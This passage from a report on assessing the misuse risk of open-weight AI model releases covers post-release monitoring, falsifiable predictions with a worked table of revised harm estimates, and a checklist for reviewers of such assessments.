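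An assessor can also look for indirect signs of misuse. Tse and colleagues suggest watching abuse of comparable closed services, monitoring modified models on public sites and sharing incident reports. If criminals start asking closed models for a new type of attack, some are probably asking open models for it too.

Assessors should write down in advance what would change their minds, because almost any later event can be made to fit a vague estimate. For example, the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026) ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major terrorist attack using AI for hacking, biology or chemistry may occur. Nobody can check these predictions until such an attack happens, so assessors also need predictions that could be proved wrong in a year without one.

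The wording of a prediction also affects which events count. The Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters about government orders restricting the release of an AI system. The US government later suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but this did not count because the models had already been released. The fixed wording prevented anyone from reinterpreting the result, but it also excluded an event relevant to the same concern. An assessor should record such near misses separately and use them to improve the next set of questions.

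Predictions for the earlier worked example might look like the table below. In the original example, the release added $6 million a year in expected harm over the best existing open model. Each row changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Observation that would count against it | Check after | Revised added harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of attackers can use the model | A compressed copy runs on much cheaper machines and keeps most of its hacking ability, which raises the share to 90% | 3 months | $18 million a year |
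| 60% of attackers can use the model | Hosting companies and investigators find that only half as many can get it working | 12 months | $3 million a year |
| Full help gives a 3% chance of success | An outside team's fine-tuned copy does much better than the developer's, which supports 4% | 6 months | $18 million a year |
| The release attracts no new attackers | Investigators' findings point to about 200 newcomers a year | 12 months | $18 million a year |
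| An equally capable open model follows within six months | None has appeared | 6 months | Still $6 million a year, but for longer |

The table includes an observation that would lower the estimate, because a list of only observations that raise it would push every revision upwards. Fixed dates are not enough. Tse and colleagues also call for new tests whenever a developer materially changes the training data, later training, architecture, tools or form of release.

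Updating the risk estimate after release can still prevent harm, even though the weights can't be recalled. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, hosting sites can remove copies, software companies can speed up fixes and DNA suppliers can tighten their checks. The developer can also apply the revised figures to its next model, which may be only weeks away.

### A checklist for reviewers

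A reviewer who is short of time should start with the baseline, the version tested and the step from test scores to success in real attacks, because mistakes there can change the estimate severalfold. The reviewer should also check what limits outside reviewers worked under, since METR had to review the gpt-oss tests without seeing OpenAI's thresholds.

| Question for the assessment | Reason for doubt |
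|---|---|
| What limit did the developer set, and when? | It chose or revised the limit after seeing the results |
| What is the release compared with? | The report says "low marginal risk" without naming and dating the baseline, or omits the total risk |
| Which version did the testers use? | They tested only the released model, or fine-tuned it but not its rivals |
| What does it cost to remove each safeguard? | The estimate credits filters that users can switch off, or a refusal rate |
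| Who are the attackers? | The report uses one average attacker, or doesn't define "novice" |
| How do test scores become chances of success? | The estimate uses a score as a probability |
| How long do the effects last? | Harms stop when a rival's model appears, but benefits continue |
| Which gains need the published weights? | The report counts downloads or papers, including work that people could have done through a service |
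| Which input could reverse the conclusion? | One net figure hides a guess about loss of control |
| How wide is the range? | The report gives only a best guess, or calls a median the expected harm |
| What could outside reviewers see and publish? | They had a few days, no access to the weights, or no view of the thresholds |
| What would show that the estimate is wrong? | The report names no observation, no date and nobody to check |
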